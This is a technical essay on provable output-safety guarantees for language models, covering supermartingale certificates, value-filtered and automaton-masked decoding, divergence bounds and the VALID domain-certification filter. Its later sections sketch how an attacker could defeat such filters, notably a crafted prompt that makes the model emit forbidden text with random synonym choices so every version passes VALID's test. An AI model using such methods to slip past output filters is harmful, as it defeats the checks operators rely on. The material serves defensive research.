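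For example, the support bot's "ordinary text" state contains every context in which no part of the address has appeared, including one in which the bot has just written "Her private email address is". The first name is then very likely to follow, and the rest of the address may be very likely after that. The upper limit of 0.001 on a leak after the first name would be false. A valid limit might be 0.9, which would make the bound for the chain useless. We could put such contexts in a separate state with V = 1, but we would then have to prove that the model rarely enters that state, whatever wording it uses.

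Several systems summarise language models with small Markov chains, but they estimate the probabilities from data. *ReGA* (2025) groups a model's internal states and counts the transitions between groups in safe texts to flag unusual ones. *ProbGuard* (2025) does this for agents. In its example of a household robot, the stove goes from off to on in 31 of 184 observed transitions from one state, which gives a probability of 16.85 percent. These probabilities are averages over the contexts in the data. An interval Markov chain needs limits that hold for each context separately, including contexts that have never occurred.

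Loose limits on the probabilities can also make a certificate useless, because their effects accumulate over a long run. If we know only that the gambler's chance of winning each bet is between 0.505 and 0.515, the bound for a start of £350 rises from 8.3 × 10^-7 to 9 × 10^-4. If the range includes 0.5, ruin is certain in the worst case and the bound is 1. For a softmax over two outcomes, an uncertainty of just over 0.02 in each logit would be enough to bring 0.5 into the range.

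The verifier must also identify which contexts count as violations. For a forbidden string, it can track how much of the string the response has matched. This is much harder if the oracle is a neural classifier. Ahmed and colleagues know of no efficient way to compute a classifier's score for a longer text from its score for the beginning, so a small summary of the text may not contain enough information to apply the oracle.

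No one appears to have proved a supermartingale certificate for a complete language model. *Martingale Foresight Sampling* (2026) applies martingale theory to text generation, but uses it to choose promising lines of reasoning and decide when to stop searching. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (2026) comes closer with a filter based on control theory. Its guarantees apply to a continuous-time model of generation, but real generation happens in discrete steps. The paper leaves a rigorous guarantee for discrete steps to future work.

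### Learned estimates of future risk

Some decoders already use estimates of future risk to steer a model away from violations. In *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models*, the starting point is an exact formula. To sample only acceptable responses, a decoder should replace the probability of each token b with

p(b | c) · (1 − h(cb)) / (1 − h(c)).

In the two-branch example, this lowers the probability of "Sure" from 0.01 to about 0.0008, and the banned token never appears. But the formula requires the exact h. Ahmed and colleagues estimate it by drawing a sample continuation and approximating the oracle's score for similar texts. They report that more than 95 percent of the resulting texts satisfy the requirement. The others can fail because h is only an estimate.

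*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier to predict the probability that the finished response will be safe, which is 1 − h. Its decoder removes every token that would bring this value below a threshold c. With exact values, the decoder would never finish an unsafe response, because the value of such a response is 0. It would also always have a token left to choose if the value at the prompt is at least c, because the current value is the average over the next tokens, so at least one token must have a value at least as high.

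The main theorem in the paper limits needless interventions, not unsafe responses. For a prompt with a safe response probability of p, the filter would interfere with at most a fraction

c/(1 − c) · (1 − p)/p

of the responses that would have been safe anyway. With p = 0.99, this is about 1 percent at c = 0.5 and 9 percent at c = 0.9. Above c = 0.99, the bound exceeds 1 and says nothing. The proof relies on exact values, and Einbinder and colleagues acknowledge that a learned estimate may break it. They therefore set the threshold using a separate collection of safe responses, which gives a statistical guarantee on the average rate of needless interventions.

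Good calibration doesn't turn an estimate into a bound either. *ProbGuard* (2026), a different system from the one for agents, estimates the probability that a partial response will end up unsafe and calibrates it against sampled completions. Suppose it assigns a risk of 0.001 to each of 1,000 contexts, and one always leads to a violation while the others never do. The estimates are perfectly calibrated, but the estimate for that one context is too low by a factor of 1,000.

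A learned estimate could still serve as a candidate for V, which a verifier would then have to check. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with suitable rewards, the exact value functions used in reinforcement learning contain certificates that a system will satisfy its requirement with probability 1. The paper tests this on a 20-by-20 grid, where a program can calculate the values exactly and check the rules at every reachable state. The certificates were valid for all the policies that satisfied their requirements and no others. The paper leaves values approximated by neural networks to future work.

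Small errors add up in such a check. If an estimate is within 0.001 of the true future risk at every context, its average after the next token can still exceed its current value by 0.002. Over 1,000 tokens, the term Tr is then 2, and the bound is vacuous. The estimate at the prompt is still accurate to within 0.001, but the local check cannot establish that.

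## Can the decoder be built so that a guarantee holds for every prompt?

The certificates so far depend on what a verifier can prove about a trained network. A developer can also change the decoder so that a guarantee holds whatever logits the network produces. Proving the guarantee then doesn't require analysing the network, so it covers every prompt, including those an attacker has designed to get around the model's training.

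### Masks and cutoffs

The simplest change is to mask forbidden tokens by setting their logits to −∞ before the softmax. Since the exponential of −∞ is 0, these tokens get a probability of exactly 0, and the other tokens share all the probability. The per-step bound is then zero, so the union bound gives a risk of zero for a sequence of any length.

The forbidden tokens usually depend on the context. For the support bot, the decoder could compare the characters written so far with the employee's email address and mask every token that would complete the address. Because the comparison uses characters, it covers every way of splitting the address into tokens.

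*A Formal Approach for Understanding the Behavior of Constrained Language Models* (Iturbide, Yovine and Carrasco, 2026) treats top-k and nucleus sampling as masks too, since both set some probabilities to zero. With these masks, the network's own output determines which tokens are removed, so a guarantee again needs a verifier, but the verifier's bound can be much looser than before. Suppose the decoder discards every token with a probability below 0.001. If a forbidden token has a nominal probability of one in a million and every logit is uncertain by plus or minus 3, its verified upper bound is 0.0004. Over 10,000 tokens of ordinary sampling, the union bound would be 4, which is vacuous. With the cutoff, the decoder always discards the token, so the risk is zero.

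The verifier still has to prove its bound at every reachable context. The decoder also needs a rule for contexts in which every token is below the cutoff. Ending the response would be safe, but keeping the most probable token could let a forbidden one through. A developer who can name the forbidden tokens would normally just mask them, so a cutoff is more useful for showing that an existing decoder already meets a requirement.

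### Requirements that an automaton can check

Masks can enforce more than a list of forbidden strings. A finite automaton is a machine with a finite number of states that reads a text one token at a time, changes state according to fixed rules, and accepts the text if it finishes in an accepting state. Regular expressions, the search patterns that programmers use, describe exactly the requirements that such machines can check.

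The decoder runs the automaton alongside the model and masks every token that would make an acceptable ending impossible. This also works for requirements that are not safety properties. To enforce "Give a ticket number in every reply", the decoder masks the end token until the reply contains a ticket number.

A plain mask distorts the distribution because it ignores how likely the model was to satisfy the requirement. In the two-branch example, masking only the banned token leaves 1 percent of responses opening with "Sure", which is 13 times the share of about 0.08 percent we would get by sampling only from the acceptable responses. These compliant answers don't contain the banned token, but they may be harmful in other ways.

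As with future risk, the exact remedy is to weight each token by the probability that the finished response will be acceptable. Sun and Meel (2026), in *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs*, point out that even counting the acceptable endings is #P-complete, so an efficient exact algorithm almost certainly doesn't exist. Their decoder, NFA-LM, replaces the language model in this calculation with a hidden Markov model trained on the language model's outputs. This much simpler model moves at random between hidden states and emits a token from each.

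For a deterministic automaton, which is in one state at a time, a program can then calculate the probability exactly. But the automaton can be enormous. Requiring the 20th token from the end to be a certain keyword takes about 2^20 states, or roughly a million. A nondeterministic automaton, which can follow several paths at once, needs only about 20. NFA-LM uses this smaller automaton and estimates the probability from a sample of possible endings.

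Even when these estimates are wrong, every sequence that NFA-LM returns satisfies the requirement. At the last token, the algorithm checks whether the automaton accepts the complete sequence and uses a weight of exactly 1 or 0 instead of an estimate, so a token that would complete a violation has a probability of zero. Poor estimates at earlier tokens can still make the text less natural or exclude acceptable sequences. If no token has a positive weight at some step, the decoder has to stop without returning a response.

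Sun and Meel tested NFA-LM on 500 constraints, such as "some keyword occurs on both sides of a separator", with outputs of up to 64 tokens and a time limit of 256 seconds. The table gives the results for the small model Gemma-4-E2B. Another language model graded the quality of the successful outputs from 1 to 4.

| Method | Constraint satisfied | Average time | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without constraints on decoding | 45.4% | 1.0 s | 2.70 |
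| XGrammar (plain mask) | 100% | 2.5 s | 1.84 |
| Ctrl-G (exact, deterministic automaton) | 43.4% | 155.6 s | 2.71 |
| NFA-LM | 100% | 28.5 s | 2.48 |

Ctrl-G failed mostly on large constraints, so its quality score probably comes from easier ones. Plain masking scored low because of the distortion. In one example, the model had finished its sentence, but the constraint still required the word "uses" after an "and". XGrammar repeated the word "end" until it was close to the length limit, then added "and uses". NFA-LM wrote a normal sentence containing both words.

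The guarantee about the distribution is much weaker than the guarantee about the constraint. It uses the total-variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of responses. With high probability, the distance between NFA-LM's distribution and the one with exact weights is at most nε, where n is the number of tokens and ε is the permitted relative error of the estimates. The experiments used ε = 0.1, so the bound for 64 tokens is 6.4, which is uninformative because the distance can never exceed 1. In the 232 cases where Sun and Meel could compute the exact weights, the largest error was 0.00315, which would give a bound of about 0.2 for 64 tokens. Even this bound compares NFA-LM with decoding guided by the hidden Markov model, not with the language model's own conditional distribution.

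### Dead ends and limits of masks

Masks can also leave the decoder with no permitted token. Iturbide and colleagues asked GPT-2 for a number between 0 and 1, permitted only outputs such as "0.5" or "0.123", and kept only the 200 most probable tokens at each step. After "0." and a digit from 1 to 5, only the end token remained. After any other digit, none of the 200 tokens fitted the format. About 43 percent of the probability led to such dead ends.

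One remedy is to mask the tokens that lead directly to a dead end. This may create a new dead end one step earlier, so the decoder has to repeat the process. In Iturbide and colleagues' version, whenever the decoder reaches a dead end during generation, it removes the last token, masks it permanently in that context and continues from there. They prove that this preserves the set of possible outputs but not their probabilities. For example, suppose the first token is A or B with equal probability, continuations of A reach a dead end 90 percent of the time, and continuations of B never do. If the decoder restarts from the beginning after each dead end, 9 percent of finished outputs start with A, compared with 50 percent if it backs up only one token.

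Dead ends are unlikely when the requirement only forbids certain strings, because thousands of other tokens remain. They are more of a problem for strict formats, especially when combined with truncation.

The more fundamental limit is what an automaton can express. A finite automaton can't even recognize nested structures of unlimited depth, such as brackets within brackets. Sun and Meel note that an efficient estimation algorithm now exists in theory for the grammars that describe such structures, but its running time grows with the 57th power of the length. Doubling the length would multiply the time by about 10^17. Harmful meaning is even harder to capture. An automaton can block every response that contains both "bleach" and "ammonia", but this would also block a warning never to mix them and would miss instructions that use brand names.

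### Bounds relative to a reference model

If nobody can describe the bad set precisely, a developer may still have a reference model that rarely produces it, for example because its training data contained nothing of the kind. Let p be the deployed model's distribution and q the reference model's. Suppose that at every context, every token b satisfies

ln(p(b | c) / q(b | c)) ≤ k.

By the chain rule, the probability of a response of T tokens is then at most exp(kT) times its probability under q. Adding up over any set B of such responses gives

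p(B) ≤ exp(kT) · q(B).

The factor exp(kT) is the same for every response in B, so we don't need to list them, but it grows exponentially with length. With k = 0.1, each token can be at most 10.5 percent more probable than under the reference model, yet over 100 tokens the factor is about 22,000. Over 1,000 tokens it is 3 × 10^43, so guaranteeing a risk of at most one in a million would require q(B) to be below 4 × 10^-50.

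Copyright research uses the same kind of bound. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) compares a model with a "safe" model that has not seen a particular copyrighted work. A model is k-near access-free if, for every prompt and every such work, no output is more than 2^k times as probable as it is under the safe model for that work. Here k counts bits for the whole output, not for each token. Any set of outputs, such as all texts substantially similar to the work, is then also at most 2^k times as probable as under the safe model. Both models see the prompt, so if a user pastes in the work and asks for a copy, the safe model copies it, and the bound allows the other model to copy it too. Vyas and colleagues consider this acceptable because a word processor would also copy the pasted text.

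Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, restates how to build such a model. The developer splits the training data into two parts, with each work in only one of them, and trains a model on each part. If d is the total-variation distance between the two models' outputs for a prompt, a combined model can achieve

k ≤ −log2(1 − d).

The decoder can guarantee a bound for every prompt if it gives each output the smaller of the two models' probabilities and rescales the results to sum to 1. The smaller probabilities add up to 1 − d, where d is the total variation distance between the models' output distributions, so rescaling multiplies them by 1/(1 − d). At d = 0.5, every output is at most twice as probable as under the model that never saw the work. At d = 0.999, the factor is 1,000. For long outputs, d is likely to be close to 1 because small differences between the models accumulate.

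Cohen also shows that near access-freeness alone doesn't prevent copying. A user can send a fixed series of prompts and recover k bits of the training data with each answer. At 10 bits per answer, a passage that compresses to 5,000 bits would take 500 prompts. For some training procedures, a single prompt containing only a work's ideas, which copyright doesn't protect, is enough to make the combined model reproduce the work word for word. Cohen proposes a different guarantee, which limits the probability that the user copies a work. If that probability would be at most β with a model that had no access to the work, it must be at most κ with the real model. Differentially private training implies this guarantee, provided the developer has removed duplicates and derivative versions of copyrighted works from the data.

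Differential privacy limits how much one item in a data set can change the probability of any result of a calculation. The limit is a factor of exp(ε). If someone publishes T results from the same data, the factors multiply to exp(Tε), just as they do for tokens. A standard result called advanced composition gives a smaller total if we accept a small chance that the factor is larger. It also applies to a language model whose log-ratio to the reference stays between −0.1 and 0.1 at every token. For 100 tokens, it gives

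p(B) ≤ 550 · q(B) + 10^-6,

instead of a factor of 22,000. The improvement is possible because the log-ratios can't all be near their maximum on a typical response. However, the added term alone uses up the whole budget if the target is one in a million.

### Average divergence grows more slowly

A developer may know only that two models are close on average. The KL divergence, which is the average log-ratio under p, adds up over the tokens of a response. If it is at most 10^-4 at every context, it is therefore at most 0.01 for 100 tokens. Pinsker's inequality states that the total-variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, so

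p(B) ≤ q(B) + √(0.01/2) ≈ q(B) + 0.07.

Applying Pinsker's inequality to each token separately gives a distance bound of 0.007 per token, which adds up to 0.71 over 100 tokens. This total grows in proportion to the length, whereas applying the inequality once to the summed KL divergence gives a bound that grows with the square root of the length. At 10,000 tokens, the per-token method gives 71 and the summed method gives 0.71.

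But 0.07 is a large addition for a rare violation. To keep the addition to one in a million using Pinsker's inequality, the total divergence would have to be 2 × 10^-12. A tighter inequality would not fully solve the problem, because a total divergence of 0.01 allows p to give the bad set a probability of about 0.0007 even if the reference model gives it 10^-10. The two distributions can be almost identical on all other responses, and the few responses with an enormous log-ratio barely affect the average. Vyas and colleagues prove a bound for rare events from KL divergence, but only by assuming that the log-ratio seldom strays far from its average.

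### VALID: rejecting responses that a guide model finds improbable

The bounds above compare two distributions that both depend on the prompt. In *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) use a reference model that never sees the prompt, so an attacker can't influence it directly through the prompt. They aim to keep a chatbot on its subject, for example by stopping a health chatbot from giving advice on tax fraud.

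Their method, VALID, combines a capable language model L with a small guide model G, trained only on text about the permitted subject. L writes a complete response y of N tokens to the prompt x. VALID accepts y if

log2(L(y | x) / G(y)) ≤ kN,

and otherwise lets L try again. After T failed attempts (T no longer stands for length here), the system declines to answer. For every prompt x, the probability that it returns y is at most

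2^(kN) · T · G(y).

The proof first bounds the probability that a single attempt returns y. If L(y | x) is greater than 2^(kN) · G(y), y always fails the test, so this probability is zero. Otherwise, it is at most L(y | x), which is at most 2^(kN) · G(y). Summing over the T attempts gives the bound.

This makes the usual attack counterproductive. A prompt such as "Repeat after me", followed by the desired text, makes L more likely to write that text, but the higher probability also makes the text fail the test. To get a response to which G assigns low probability, the attacker has to find a prompt that keeps L's probability for it just below the limit.

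The limit scales with N because log-ratios grow with length. Emde and colleagues give an example in which L assigns every token a probability of 0.1, while G assigns 0.05 to each token of an on-topic response and 0.01 to each token of an off-topic one. The ratio of L to G is then 2 per on-topic token and 10 per off-topic token. A ten-token on-topic response has a total ratio of 1,024, but a one-token off-topic response has a ratio of 10, so no fixed limit would separate the two kinds. With k = 2, which permits a ratio of 4 per token, VALID accepts on-topic responses of any length and rejects off-topic ones. With one attempt, the certificate for a ten-token off-topic response is (4 · 0.01)^10, or about 10^-14.

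### What the experiments certified

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. The guide models had 34 to 184 million parameters, and the main models had 2 to 8 billion. The team set k so that VALID wrongly rejected 10 percent of on-topic test responses. For at least 95 percent of the off-topic test responses, the certificate was below 10^-10 for every possible prompt.

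A stricter test uses the largest certificate in the off-topic test set. In the medical experiment, this maximum was 10^-5 when VALID wrongly rejected 15 percent of on-topic responses. The table shows the effect on a medical benchmark, where a question counted as correct only if the main model chose the right answer and VALID accepted the reference explanation.

| Largest certificate in the off-topic test set | Benchmark score |
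|---|---|
| No certificate | 73.4% |
| 10^-5 | 66.7% |
| 10^-10 | 47.7% |

Allowing up to five attempts roughly halved the wrongful rejections for k above 2 and raised the bound only fivefold. If each attempt had failed independently with the same 10 percent probability, only 1 in 100,000 on-topic requests would have gone unanswered. The actual improvement was much smaller, which suggests that the rejections are concentrated in certain prompts.

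The certificates were less consistent for off-topic text that the main model itself had written. Emde and colleagues compared each certificate with the probability that L had given the response under an ordinary prompt. At a wrongful rejection rate of 10 percent, the median certificate was 33 orders of magnitude lower than that probability. But for a tenth of the responses, the certificate was at least 8 orders of magnitude higher, so it did not prove that VALID had made them any less likely.

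Short responses are especially difficult because even a good guide gives them a fairly high probability. "Once a year" is a reasonable answer to a question about tax returns but a terrible one to "How often should I shower?", and G can't tell the two cases apart because it doesn't see the prompt. For the medical tests, the researchers removed ambiguous responses and focused on those with at least 10 tokens. They also acknowledge that a weak guide often can't tell a statement from its opposite, so VALID can keep a chatbot on its subject but probably can't make its medical advice safe.

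### From one response to the forbidden set

Each certificate limits the probability of one response, but an operator needs to limit the total probability of all forbidden ones. For an example service that answers 10 requests per second and can tolerate one response from an off-topic test set per year, Emde and colleagues recommend a certificate of about 10^-9. At 315 million requests a year, this keeps the expected number of times any single response appears below one. But if the test set contains 10,000 responses, the certificates permit up to about 3,150 appearances a year in total, and the real forbidden set is far larger than any test set.

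The gap can be large enough for VALID to accept forbidden text every time. Suppose k = 5.35, the value that best separated on-topic from off-topic responses in the medical experiment, so the permitted ratio is about 41 per token. Suppose also that a forbidden text has 100 tokens and that each position can hold any of three synonyms, each with a probability of 0.01 under G. With one attempt, the certificate for each version of the text is (41 · 0.01)^100, or about 10^-39. An attacker then finds a prompt that makes L write this text and choose among the synonyms at random. Each synonym has a probability of 1/3 under L, so the ratio is 33 per token and every version passes the test. The system always returns forbidden text for this prompt, even though every certificate is correct. With only two synonyms per position, the ratio would be 50 and VALID would reject every version.

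The missing quantity is the guide's total probability on the forbidden set. Let F_N be the set of forbidden responses with N tokens. Adding up the certificates over this set gives, for every prompt x,

P(the system returns a response in F_N | x) ≤ 2^(kN) · T · G(F_N).

Vyas and colleagues use this step from single outputs to sets in their work on copyright. In the example with two synonyms, G(F_N) is 0.02^100 and the bound is about 10^-9. With three synonyms, G(F_N) is 0.03^100 and the bound exceeds 1, as it must. To cover all lengths, we sum the bounds over all N.

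Emde and colleagues consider this sum impractical because the forbidden set is exponentially large and hard to describe. Since G doesn't depend on the prompt, a developer would have to estimate the set's total probability under G only once, and could try sampling from G to do so. But at k = 5.35, the factor 2^(kN) is already 1.6 × 10^32 for 20 tokens. Limiting the risk to one in a million would require G(F_N) to be below 6 × 10^-39, which is too small to verify with any feasible number of samples.

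A fixed limit on the total log-ratio would avoid the exponential factor. With a limit of 20 bits, the factor is about a million at any length, and a guide probability of 10^-12 would be enough. Confirming that probability would still take about 3 × 10^12 sampled responses without a violation. The filter would also become much stricter for long answers. In the earlier example with a ratio of 2 per token, it would reject every on-topic response of more than 20 tokens.

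A developer could instead choose a guide whose total probability on a set of responses is easy to calculate. A hidden Markov model has this property for any set that a deterministic automaton of manageable size can describe. But for such a set, a mask on the main model already reduces the risk to zero. The calculation would be most useful when no automaton can describe the forbidden responses, and no one has an exact way to do it in that case.
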